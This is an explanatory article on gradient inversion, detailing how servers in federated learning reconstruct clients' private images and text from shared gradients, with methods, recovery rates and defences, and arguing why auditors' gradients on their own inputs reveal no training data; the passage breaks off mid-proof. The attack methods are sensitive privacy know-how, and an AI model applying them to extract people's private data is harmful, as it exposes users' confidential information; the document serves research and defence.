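# Gradient inversion in federated learning and in AI audits: why the attack transfers poorly and when it applies

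## Gradients, training runs and what an auditor may see

Gradient inversion is a privacy attack on machine learning that tries to recover training examples from a gradient. A gradient is a long list of numbers, calculated repeatedly during training, that gives the direction in which to adjust a model to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Those examples may be private, such as a patient's scan or a message typed on a phone. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that someone who has both the gradient and the model can sometimes recover the examples by adjusting a made-up input until its gradient matches the observed one.

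The attack comes from research on federated learning, in which many phones or hospitals train one model together by sharing gradients while keeping their data local. Gradients also matter to outside auditors, who test AI models for dangerous or discriminatory behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute in which auditors ask for more access to models and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. Whether gradient inversion gives companies a good reason to withhold gradients depends on whose data were used to compute them.

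### Weights, loss and two gradients

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. We write $f(x; w)$ for the output of a network with weights $w$ on an input $x$. In training, each input comes with a label $y$, the right answer. For an image classifier, the label might be "cat"; for a language model, it is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. A loss function $\ell$ measures the gap between output and label as a single number.

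The **parameter gradient** is the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, for a given input and label. It has one entry per weight, which means billions for a large language model. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The **input gradient** is the derivative of the loss, or of some output, with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. For an image, it has one entry per pixel. A text token cannot change by a small amount, so for text the input gradient is the derivative with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.

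A model with two weights shows the difference between a parameter gradient and an input gradient. Let the output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with weights $(2, -1)$, input $(3, 1)$ and label 3. The output is 5, so the error is 2. With half the squared error as the loss, the parameter gradient is the input scaled by the error, $(6, 2)$, and the input gradient is the weights scaled by the error, $(4, -2)$. This simple relation doesn't hold for a deep network as a whole, but the example makes it less surprising that a parameter gradient can reveal the input behind it.

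Training uses the parameter gradient to change the weights. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest method, the software draws a batch of $B$ examples, averages their parameter gradients into a per-batch gradient $g_t$, and takes a small step in the opposite direction:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_w\, \ell(f(x_i; w_t), y_i), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets their size. With a batch of one and $\eta = 0.05$, the two-weight model moves from $(2, -1)$ to $(1.7, -1.1)$. Its output on the same input falls from 5 to 4, which halves the error.

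Batch sizes vary enormously, and averaging over many examples mixes them much more thoroughly than averaging over a few. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, mention an earlier experiment that trained a handwritten-digit recogniser on batches of 60 images. For language-model pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) uses a baseline of 4 million tokens per batch, and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) builds up to 50 and 75 million.

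### What a training run leaves behind

In each training step, a forward pass computes the model's outputs, a backward pass computes the gradients, and an update then changes the weights (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *GoCkpt*). The software needs each gradient only for that step's update and ordinarily does not keep it afterwards. A run of a million steps therefore produces a million per-batch gradients but by default saves none of them.

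A training run does leave a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the state of training at particular moments. Engineers save them mainly so that, after a failure, they can load the latest one and repeat only the steps since. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, failed 112 times in 90 days on 992 processors.

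A checkpoint that can restart training has to hold more than the weights. Most large models train with Adam, an optimizer that replaces the plain step above with one based on running averages of past gradients and of their squares. These two averages are the optimizer state, and each is as large as the model. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes the system ByteDance uses, lists the other contents: a full-precision copy of the weights, the step number, the learning-rate schedule, and the states of the random-number generator and the data loader, the component that feeds in the training text. ByteDance's loader includes a buffer of tokens waiting to go into a batch, so such a checkpoint could contain a little raw training text that can be read without using gradients.

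Optimizer state takes up most of a typical training checkpoint. *FastPersist* (2024) puts the total at about 14 bytes per weight, with 2 for the weight itself and 12 for the Adam optimizer, or roughly 2.5 terabytes for a model with 175 billion weights. Running the model doesn't require the optimizer state, so "a checkpoint" may mean either the whole training state or only the weights.

Within a company, developers also use checkpoints to test a model during training and to pass it from pretraining to post-training, the later stage that shapes its behaviour. Wan and colleagues counted how often ByteDance's staff had to rearrange a checkpoint for a different set of machines over six months. Staff did this 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to move a model between stages and 19,844 times for evaluation. Laboratories therefore routinely share checkpoints with their own evaluators,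 even where they do not do so with outsiders.

Anyone with two checkpoints can subtract one from the other to get a weight difference, which is the combined effect of all the training steps between them. The final weights, which the developer deploys, reflect the whole run.

Training runs do not always discard their gradients. Yao and colleagues built a checkpointing system that saves compressed gradients, as often as once per step, and rebuilds the training state from them after a failure. They saved gradients because a gradient is only as large as the model, while the change in the full training state, which includes Adam's two averages, is three times as large. A developer with such a system would have a store of per-batch gradients that most developers lack. Some developers also publish nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (2025) released every intermediate checkpoint of its language model and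 the tokens used to train the base model, which leaves an attacker little to reconstruct from that stage.

### One round of federated learning

McMahan and colleagues at Google proposed federated learning for data such as the photos on a phone or the text its owner types. A central server coordinates training across the participating devices, called clients. One round of training goes as follows.

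1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$.
2. Each client computes an update from its own private data.
3. The client sends the update to the server. The data never leave the device.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and applies the result to the model.

In the simplest version, FedSGD, the update is a parameter gradient. Client $k$, with $n_k$ of the $n$ examples in the round, computes the average gradient $g_k$ over its data, and the server sets

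$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

In the more common version, FedAvg, each client takes several gradient descent steps on its own and sends back the resulting weights. This saves communication, which is the scarce resource when the clients are phones. The server can subtract the weights it sent out to get the client's weight difference. After a single plain step, that difference is the gradient multiplied by $-\eta$. After many steps, it is a sum of gradients, each computed at slightly different weights.

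McMahan and colleagues expected this design to protect privacy. They argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but it doesn't rule out an update revealing all of the private data, so the protection depends on the second claim. They knew of cases where that one fails. If a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They thought it would be harder, though still possible, to extract private information from a sum of many gradients from a dense image model.

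Work on gradient inversion usually assumes that the attacker is the server, since it receives every update the clients send. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive servers from active ones. A passive server, also called "honest but curious", follows the protocol and studies the updates it receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) treats this as the assumption underlying most deployed systems. An active server tampers with the model before sending it out, choosing weights that make the returned gradient leak more. This often lets it recover more data, but a client may notice the strange weights. Both kinds of server are trying to recover client data that they did not choose.

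### The auditor of a finished model

An auditor usually arrives when training is over, or nearly so, and wants to know how the model behaves. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort the auditor's possible access into levels borrowed from software testing:

- **Black-box access** allows the auditor to write inputs and read the outputs.
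- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the interior, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, or some of its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output.
- **White-box access** is full access to the weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further on data of the auditor's choosing.

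"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also describes "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any white-box procedure through an interface but cannot copy the weights. The paper uses a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how the developer built the model, including its code and training data.

Papers define these access levels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, keep the three levels and likewise reserve full access to gradients for white-box access, but they move some fine-tuning down to grey-box. They also list checkpoints under black-box access, meaning that the auditor can query earlier versions of the model but does not receive their files. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns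 investigations after an incident, also includes checkpoints, training configuration and training data in "white-box" access. An agreement that promises only "white-box access" could therefore mean a set of weights or most of the records of a training run.

"Gradients" is similarly ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues describe gradient access as a view of the model's "training signals", which a reader could take to mean a record of what happened in training. In an ordinary white-box audit, though, the auditor supplies an input, and a label if the calculation needs one, and the software computes new gradients.

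Most audit methods still do not use gradients. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes the majority of current and proposed methods as black-box. Goyal and colleagues measured the benefit of extra access and found it decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Extra access mattered less than data and computing power for estimating how differently a model treats two groups. But they compared levels of access from outputs to activations and did not include gradients, so their results do not show how useful gradients are. The case for gradients rests on particular techniques, two of which are in common use.

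One use of gradients in an audit is to search for inputs that make a model fail. The auditor picks a bad outcome, such as a wrong classification, and defines a score that rises as the model gets closer to it. The gradient of that score with respect to the input shows how to change the input to raise the score, and the auditor keeps adjusting the input until the model fails or progress stops. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Casper and colleagues report that for image models this is much more effective than unguided search. Text is harder because tokens are discrete, so methods for language models use gradients to suggest which tokens to swap and then test the swaps. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) treats auditing in general as this kind of search. One of its targets is a harmless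 prompt beginning "Barack Obama" that a model completes with something toxic.

Auditors also use gradients for attribution, which divides responsibility for an output among the parts of the input. Attribution can matter legally, because people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation in the European Union. A basic method, Input × Gradient, multiplies each part of the input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In language models, the parts are usually token embeddings, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In the two-weight model, the derivative of the output is $(2, -1)$ and the input is $(3, 1)$, so the contributions are 6 and −1, which add up to the output of 5. Attribution is harder in real language models, which write one token at a time. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled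 Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can build up over those steps and that different methods can give very different scores.

Both techniques rely on input gradients. An auditor with white-box access can also compute parameter gradients, and does so whenever fine-tuning the model, but the auditor supplies the examples in that case too. The table compares the auditor's position with that of the federated-learning server.

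| | Who picks the data | Who knows the weights | Who sees the gradient | What is secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Federated-learning server** | The client | The server and the client | The server, and the client that computed it | The client's private examples |
| **Auditor of a finished model** | The auditor | The developer, and the auditor if given a copy | The auditor | The developer's training data, and the weights if the auditor has no copy |

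## How gradient inversion works in federated learning

A federated-learning server has most of what it needs for an inversion attack. It knows the network's structure and current weights, and it receives a gradient from each client, but not the client's examples. Inverting that gradient, called the target gradient $g$, means finding inputs, and usually labels, that would have produced $g$ at those weights.

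An attacker can reconstruct a client's training data from its gradient in three main ways. In gradient matching, the attacker guesses an input and adjusts it until its gradient matches the one the client shared. In closed-form recovery, the attacker solves for the input directly at a layer where the algebra is simple. For text, the attacker can also test every token in the vocabulary against the gradient.

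### Gradient matching

Gradient matching is the method that Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has four steps:

1. Fill a made-up input $x'$ and label $y'$ with random noise.
2. Compute the parameter gradient that $x'$ and $y'$ produce at the known weights.
3. Measure the squared distance between this gradient and the target gradient.
4. Change $x'$ and $y'$ slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, then return to step 2.

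The attack therefore looks for

$$\arg\min_{x',\,y'} \; \big\lVert \nabla_w\, \ell(f(x'; w), y') - g \big\rVert^2$$

Step 4 needs the derivative of a gradient, so the network has to be smooth enough to differentiate twice. The usual activation function, ReLU, is not smooth because it turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function. They ran all their experiments on networks with random, untrained weights.

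Under those conditions the attack worked very well. On handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces, the average squared pixel error was below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an earlier method left errors above 0.2. For text, Zhu and colleagues attacked the language model BERT by adjusting token embeddings, then replacing each with the nearest real token. After 30 rounds of adjustment, three sentences from a conference website were largely readable. Batches were harder to recover because a batch of $N$ images has $N!$ equivalent orderings, which hindered the search. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by adjusting one image at a time, but larger batches still took more iterations.

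An attacker can match the gradient perfectly and still recover the wrong data. In the two-weight model described earlier, with weights $(2, -1)$, the gradient $(6, 2)$ came from the input $(3, 1)$ with an error of 2. The input $(6, 2)$ with label 9 has an error of 1 and produces the same gradient. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a systematic review of these attacks, prove more generally that if the batch contains more numbers than the gradient does, some other batch produces the same gradient. Large networks have many more weights than a small batch has pixels, but Du and colleagues expect attacks to fail well before the theoretical limit, because networks are sparse and attackers have limited computing power.

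Later attacks narrow the search with a prior, or knowledge of what a plausible input looks like. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so an attacker can add a penalty for roughness to the objective. A stronger prior is an image generator trained on similar pictures. The attacker searches over the generator's settings instead of pixels, so every guess looks like a picture. However, the generator can only produce the kinds of images it has learned to produce. Du and colleagues found that a generator trained on the ImageNet photo collection did poorly on images in unfamiliar styles, such as cartoon guitars.

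### Closed-form recovery at a linear layer

The ambiguity in the two-weight model disappears if the neuron has a bias, a number that it adds to its weighted sum whatever the input. The sum is then $z = w \cdot x + b$. Let $c = \partial \ell / \partial z$ be the error at that neuron. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial \ell / \partial w}{\partial \ell / \partial b} = x$$

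The attacker divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets the input. Suppose the input is $(2, -1, 3)$ and the error is 0.5. The weight gradient is $(1, -0.5, 1.5)$ and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second returns exactly $(2, -1, 3)$, without guessing or a prior. This works as long as the error is not zero.

With two examples in the batch, the division gives a mixture of the two inputs. If the second input is $(4, 1, -1)$ and its error at the same neuron is 1.5, the averaged weight gradient is $(3.5, 0.5, 0)$ and the averaged bias gradient is 1. The attacker therefore gets $(3.5, 0.5, 0)$, which is a quarter of the first input plus three quarters of the second, in proportion to their errors. At another neuron, where the errors are 0.5 and −0.25, the same division gives $(0, -3, 7)$, which looks like neither input.

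ReLU can isolate one example's contribution to a neuron's gradient. When an example makes a neuron's sum negative, the neuron's output and error are both zero, so the example adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. A neuron fires when its sum is positive. If it fires on only one example in the batch, an attacker can recover that example exactly from the neuron's gradient. Earlier attacks recovered only these isolated examples.

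*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes how the server can use the examples it has recovered to recover more. Once the server has an example, it can compute that example's share of the gradient and subtract it. Some neurons that fired on two examples then have only one left, which the server can also recover. In the numerical example, suppose a third neuron fires only on the first input, so the server recovers $(2, -1, 3)$. Subtracting that input's share from the first neuron's gradients leaves a weight gradient of $(3, 0.75, -0.75)$ and a bias gradient of 0.75. Their ratio is $(4, 1, -1)$, the second input. The idea comes from erasure codes, which transmit overlapping combinations of the pieces of a message so that a receiver can rebuild any pieces that go missing.

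Subtracting a mixture would corrupt every later step, so the server first tests each candidate. It runs the candidate through its own copy of the model with every possible label and compares each resulting bias gradient with the observed one. A genuine example fits when paired with its true label, so the test also reveals the label.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on a single FedSGD step of a two-layer network with random weights and 1,000 ReLU neurons in its first layer. The table gives the average share of the batch that a passive server recovered. HARUS is a set of smartphone motion-sensor readings, and the other datasets contain images.

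| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| SVHN | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The headline figure of 94 to 100% recovery at batch sizes up to 128 is correct for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not for the other image sets. MNIST, the set of handwritten digits that was easiest for gradient matching in 2019, is the hardest for this attack. On every dataset, recovery falls steeply between 64 and 256 examples, because the process stops when no neuron isolates a new example. In one batch of 256, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples over five passes and then stopped, with 61 recovered in total.

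Gradient inversion recovers unusual examples first because they activate neurons that few other examples do. The average recovery rate therefore understates the risk to a client whose data look different from everyone else's.

The attack needs a fully connected first layer, in which every neuron receives the whole input. Most image models begin with convolutional layers, in which each neuron receives only a small patch. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional layers to future work.

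### Exact text recovery from transformers

Discrete tokens make gradient matching harder, but a language model's vocabulary is fixed, so an attacker can list every possible token. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) used that list to recover whole batches of text exactly.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the layer. Its attention layers multiply these vectors by weight matrices. Put the vectors for all $b$ tokens in the batch into the rows of a matrix $Z$. The gradient for one of the weight matrices, $W$, is then

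$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = Z^{\top} D$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the batch and $D$ contains the errors at the layer's output, with one row per token. Each column of this gradient is a mixture of the same $b$ token vectors in different proportions, just as the two neurons above gave different mixtures of the same two inputs. A single column does not identify any token. Taken together, though, the columns span the same space as the token vectors, meaning that combinations of either set reach exactly the same points.

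In the numerical example, the mixtures $(3.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0, -3, 7)$ define the plane $-x_1 + 7x_2 + 3x_3 = 0$. Both true inputs, $(2, -1, 3)$ and $(4, 1, -1)$, lie in that plane. A wrong guess such as $(1, 1, 1)$ does not, so the attacker can reject it. If the batch had a third input outside the plane, the mixtures would span all of three-dimensional space, and the attacker could not reject any guess this way.

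The batch must have fewer tokens than the layer is wide, $b < d$, which is the main limit on the method. The proof also requires the rows of $D$ to be linearly independent, so that the columns mix the tokens in enough different ways. Petrov and colleagues report that this holds in practice. Under these conditions, a randomly chosen wrong vector has zero probability of lying in the span. Because computers round numbers, the method actually tests whether a candidate's distance from the span is below a small threshold.

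The attack has two stages.

1. The attacker takes every token in the vocabulary at every position, computes its vector at the first attention layer, and keeps the tokens that pass the test there.
2. The attacker builds sentences from left to right. For each partial sentence, the attacker tries every surviving token as the next one, runs the result through the first block of the network, and tests the new vector against the gradient of the second attention layer.

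The second stage works because, in decoder models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The attacker can therefore confirm the start of a sentence without knowing how it ends. In one GPT-2 batch of 32 sentences and 391 tokens, the first stage cut roughly 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second picked out the correct 32. In encoder models such as BERT, every vector depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to test complete sentences and the search soon becomes too large.

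Petrov and colleagues measured success with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which score the overlap in single words and word pairs, with 100 for a complete match. They used three datasets of short sentences, typically 4 to 27 words long. On LLaMA-2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, ROUGE-1 was between 98.2 and 99.7 for batches of 128 sentences. On GPT-2, which has a width of 768, the score for film-review sentences fell from 98.0 at a batch size of 32 to 2.8 at 64 and zero at 128. Larger models tend to be wider, so they can leak more text from a single gradient.

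The limit applies to tokens, so long documents reach it quickly. The attack recovered a single legal text of 512 tokens perfectly from GPT-2. Eight texts of that length would contain 4,096 tokens, which equals the width of LLaMA-2 7B.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) aims to work better on long texts and larger batches. It uses the span to rank tokens instead of as a strict test, and assembles the best ones into candidate sentences with the help of a fluency score. It then computes the gradient that each candidate would produce, picks the sentence that best explains the observed gradient, subtracts its contribution and repeats, adjusting the weight on each chosen sentence as it goes. This last stage partly resembles both gradient matching and the peeling attack on images. Removing it caused the largest drop in performance.

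Li and Li compared the two attacks on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. With eight reviews in a batch, SOMP scored 88.4 on ROUGE-1 and 73.5 on ROUGE-2, against 69.3 and 39.2 for DAGER. With sixteen, the scores were 76.4 and 31.6. Their main table labels the last two scores ROUGE-L, a measure of matching word sequences, but its entries for the same reviews at smaller batch sizes are identical to the ROUGE-2 scores in the appendix.

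Li and Li also plot results for batches of up to 128 reviews and describe the recovered text as still meaningful, but they do not state a score. Even at a batch size of eight, several of their reconstructions end by repeating the last few words, which is a reason for some caution about "meaningful". An attacker could learn a good deal from such text, but it is not exact recovery.

DAGER's strict test can also fail when the gradient is slightly inaccurate. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test with a search like the one in gradient matching. It starts from random embeddings drawn from a prior based on the typical embeddings at each position in ordinary text. It then adjusts them until the vectors they produce at the first 15 layers are as close as possible to the spans of the corresponding gradients. On Gemma-3-4B, with one to eight sequences of 16 tokens, TIGER's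 ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 92.2 to 99.1, slightly above DAGER's.

The gap between DAGER and TIGER was much larger when Kalikman and colleagues added random noise to the gradient. At the lowest noise level they tried, DAGER scored zero, while TIGER scored 97.4 on a single sequence and 83.9 on eight. At 100 times that noise, TIGER scored 71.1 on one sequence and 19.4 on eight. These batches were small, with at most 128 tokens, and the token limit applies to TIGER too.

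DAGER also scored zero when Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in a 16-bit format, while TIGER's score fell only from 99.1 to 94.5. But Petrov and colleagues had reported scores above 99 for DAGER on 16-bit versions of LLaMA-3. The two teams used different models, and Kalikman and colleagues loosened one of DAGER's thresholds to make it work on theirs, so the failure may be partly due to settings.

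### What the attacker needs

All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the weights and has a gradient computed on data the attacker has not seen. Without the weights, the attacker could not compute the gradient of a guess, check a recovered image or calculate a token's vector at the second layer. The batch must also be small enough, and the limit depends on the method. The span test requires fewer tokens than the layer's width, and closed-form recovery requires that enough neurons fire on a single remaining example.

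Many attacks need more than this. Du and colleagues rank the extra assumptions by how easily a real server could satisfy them:

- **Basic information:** the gradient, the model, the size of each input and the number of examples. A server ordinarily has all of these.
- **General priors:** common knowledge about the data, such as the smoothness of photographs.
- **The data distribution:** enough similar data to train an image generator.
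- **Training details:** the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes over its data.
- **Batch statistics:** the averages and variances that some networks compute over each batch, which a client doesn't normally have to send.
- **Malicious behaviour:** changes to the model before the client receives it.

Most of the attacks on text are near the top of this list. DAGER needs no prior, while SOMP and TIGER use general knowledge of language. TIGER also assumes that the attacker knows the length of every sequence in the batch, which is slightly more information than a server would automatically have.

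### Passive and active servers

A passive server can use only the gradients that an honestly trained model produces, while an active server can choose weights that keep the examples from mixing in the gradient.

In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's active attack, the server shifts the biases in the first layer so that some neurons fire on one example, others on two or three, and a few on many, in proportions that keep the peeling process going. Without any data of its own, the server recovered 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet images. When it used one batch of similar data to set the biases more precisely, it recovered every example from HARUS batches of up to 512.

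Other active attacks insert an extra fully connected layer at the front of the network, or set the early convolutional layers to pass the image through unchanged. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reviewed these methods from the client's side and concluded that an active attack cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect. Standard software blocks the crudest version, because if the server sends weights for a layer that the client's model doesn't have, the loading function either reports an error or ignores them. A client can also spot filters that copy their input, or disabled attention layers.

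Detection can fail, though. One existing check looks for a single example whose gradient is much larger than those of the rest of the batch combined. Wang and Li ran this check against an attack that inserts an extra layer, and the warning score stayed near zero, below the alarm threshold of 1. The score was low because the attack separates many examples at once, so no single one stands out.

The hardest attack for a client to counter is SEER, which trains the malicious weights together with a secret decoder instead of setting them by hand. The weights and gradients look ordinary, yet the server can extract an image from a batch of 512. According to Wang and Li, SEER depends on batch normalization, a component that rescales each example using statistics from the whole batch. Newer networks often use other methods, and federated learning tends to avoid batch normalization because it makes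 training less stable. SEER also works only if the client takes a single training step.

Wang and Li make a reasonably strong case against active servers for the attacks they examined. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's bias changes came later, and their experiments measure how much data the server recovers, not whether a client would notice the changes. Detection also doesn't protect clients from a passive server, which sends out an unaltered model.

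### The dispute over practical risk

Du and colleagues did study passive servers, and they were not very worried either. They describe gradient inversion as "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Their experiments covered gradient matching on images, mostly with the kinds of deep networks that people actually use, and they found several limits:

- **Image and batch size.** On the network ResNet-18, attacks worked well for images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. They struggled with larger images and batches.
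- **Stage of training.** Du and colleagues attacked nine models over 100 rounds of training. Reconstruction worked only in the early rounds. For one of the models, VGG-11, it failed after about round 15.
- **Detail.** Even good reconstructions could miss the sensitive part. The attacks recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed.
- **Processing.** Clients often compress gradients to save bandwidth. Rounding each entry to 2 bits stopped the attacks on ResNet-18 and cost no more than 5% in accuracy.

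They also found that reconstruction deteriorates when a client takes several training steps before reporting back.

Du and colleagues wrote that a passive server using closed-form methods could recover only a single image from a shallow network. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have since disproved that claim by recovering most of a batch of 128 images, but their network is also shallow, with random weights and a fully connected first layer. They have not shown that a passive server could do the same to a trained ResNet, so Du and colleagues' assessment of ordinary image models largely holds.

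Du and colleagues' assessment looks out of date for language models. They judged the threat to text to be limited, but ran no experiments on it. The span test doesn't have the weaknesses they found in gradient matching. It uses linear algebra, so it doesn't depend on a smooth path from a random guess to the right answer, and it works on trained models. Petrov and colleagues attacked GPT-2 after two further passes of training and scored 96.4 at a batch size of 32, compared with 98.0 before that training. Transformers also have the necessary linear layers as standard, so the attack doesn't require the client to use an unusual architecture. When the test succeeds, it returns the exact words, including any names or numbers.

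The argument about easy defences is less settled. Zhu and colleagues found that rounding gradients to 8-bit integers stopped their attack but cut the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 53.7%, a far larger drop than Du and colleagues found with 2-bit rounding. The size of the drop presumably depends on how the client rounds the gradients. Kalikman and colleagues have shown that 16-bit gradients and light noise are not enough to protect text, but they did not test 2-bit rounding, which may still work.

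Adding noise to gradients may reduce accuracy less in language models than it did in Zhu and colleagues' image classifier. When Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with the highest noise level they used against TIGER, the model's accuracy on a question-answering test barely changed. That level reduced the attack's score to 19.4 for eight sequences, although the attack could still recover much of a single sequence. A client that fine-tunes a language model on a few short texts and sends the raw gradient should therefore expect that a passive server can read them. Larger batches combined with modest noise make that much harder, but none of these experiments establishes a noise level at which the text is safe from a better attack.

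## Why a gradient on the auditor's own input contains no hidden example

Like a federated-learning server, an auditor with white-box access can compute the gradient that a guessed input would produce and then adjust the guess. The server can also compare that gradient with one that a client computed on data the server has never seen. The auditor of a finished model ordinarily has no such client gradient.

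### The missing target

The argument has three premises:

1. Gradient inversion takes an observed parameter gradient and returns the inputs and labels that produced it.
2. The result discloses something only if the attacker did not already have those inputs and labels.
3. The auditor chose the inputs and labels behind every gradient the auditor receives.

It follows that an auditor who inverts a gradient gets back the auditor's own data.

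The first two premises match how researchers define the attack. *GI-PIP* (2024) calls the server's access to clients' gradients and the model's parameters the "fundamental condition" for launching it. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who knows the architecture and the weights and wants a victim client's training data. Both papers concern federated learning, so the conclusion about auditors is a deduction from their definitions. That conclusion also depends on the third premise, which can fail in several ways.

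Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, put the problem in terms of probability. The attacker starts with a prior $p(x)$, which is how plausible each input $x$ seems before the attacker sees the gradient $g$. The best possible attacker, if only exact recovery counts, then picks

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\; \big[\log p(g \mid x) + \log p(x)\big]$$

Gradient inversion can be treated as Bayesian inference, which scores each candidate input by how well it explains the observed gradient and how plausible it was beforehand. The gradient matching of 2019 is the special case in which every input is equally plausible beforehand and the gradient carries Gaussian noise. An auditor who chose the input already knows it, so their prior assigns it probability 1 and every other input probability 0. No gradient can change those probabilities, so the auditor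 has nothing left to infer.

The linear-layer example shows what the auditor does learn. Suppose that the auditor, not a client, entered the input $(2, -1, 3)$ and chose the label 4, with half the squared error as the loss, and that the error was again 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient still returns $(2, -1, 3)$, which the auditor already knew, and the only new number is the error. Since the error is the output minus the label, the output must have been 4.5, so

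$$2w_1 - w_2 + 3w_3 + b = 4.5$$

This is a fact about the weights, and here the auditor could have learned it by asking for the output. Four suitable inputs would give enough equations to solve for all three weights and the bias, so gradients can help an auditor recover a model that the developer wants to keep secret. But none of the equations contains a training example. The training data affect them only through the values of $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ and $b$.

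### If the auditor has the weights

That indirect influence needs a more careful argument. Let $D$ be the private training data and $W$ the final weights. The auditor chooses $x$ and $y$, and the gradient is

$$G = \nabla_w\, \ell(f(x; w), y)\,\Big|_{w = W}$$

An auditor who has $W$ can calculate $G$ without any help, so receiving it from the developer adds no information about the training data or anything else. Information theory gives a compact way to write this. The entropy $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about $A$ in bits, and the mutual information $I(A; B)$ is the amount by which learning $B$ reduces that uncertainty. Once the auditor knows $W$, $x$ and $y$, only one value of $G$ is possible, and therefore

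$$I(D; G \mid W, x, y) \;\le\; H(G \mid W, x, y) = 0$$

The proof assumes that the auditor has the same version of the model that the developer ran, and that the calculation uses nothing else. The result still holds if there are random effects unrelated to the training data, such as dropout, which switches off some neurons at random. The gradient then has several possible values, but which one occurs reveals nothing about $D$.

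The same reasoning applies to input gradients, activations, and the weights produced when the auditor fine-tunes the model on the auditor's own examples. So if a company has published its weights or given them to the auditor, refusing to compute gradients on the auditor's inputs protects no training data.

### If the auditor has only an interface

Under the "de facto" white-box access described earlier, the auditor can request gradients but has no copy of $W$, so each gradient may reveal something new about the weights, and through them about the data. But by the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, if $D$ affects some record $T$ only through $W$, then $T$ cannot contain more information about $D$ than $W$ does.

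Here $T$ is the complete list of the auditor's queries and the answers. The theorem applies even if the auditor plans each query in light of the earlier answers:

1. Let $U$ be the auditor's own random choices and $S$ any randomness in the interface, both unrelated to $D$ and $W$. The first query depends on $U$. The first answer depends on that query, $W$ and $S$. The second query depends on $U$ and the first answer, and so on. The whole of $T$ is therefore a function of $W$, $U$ and $S$.
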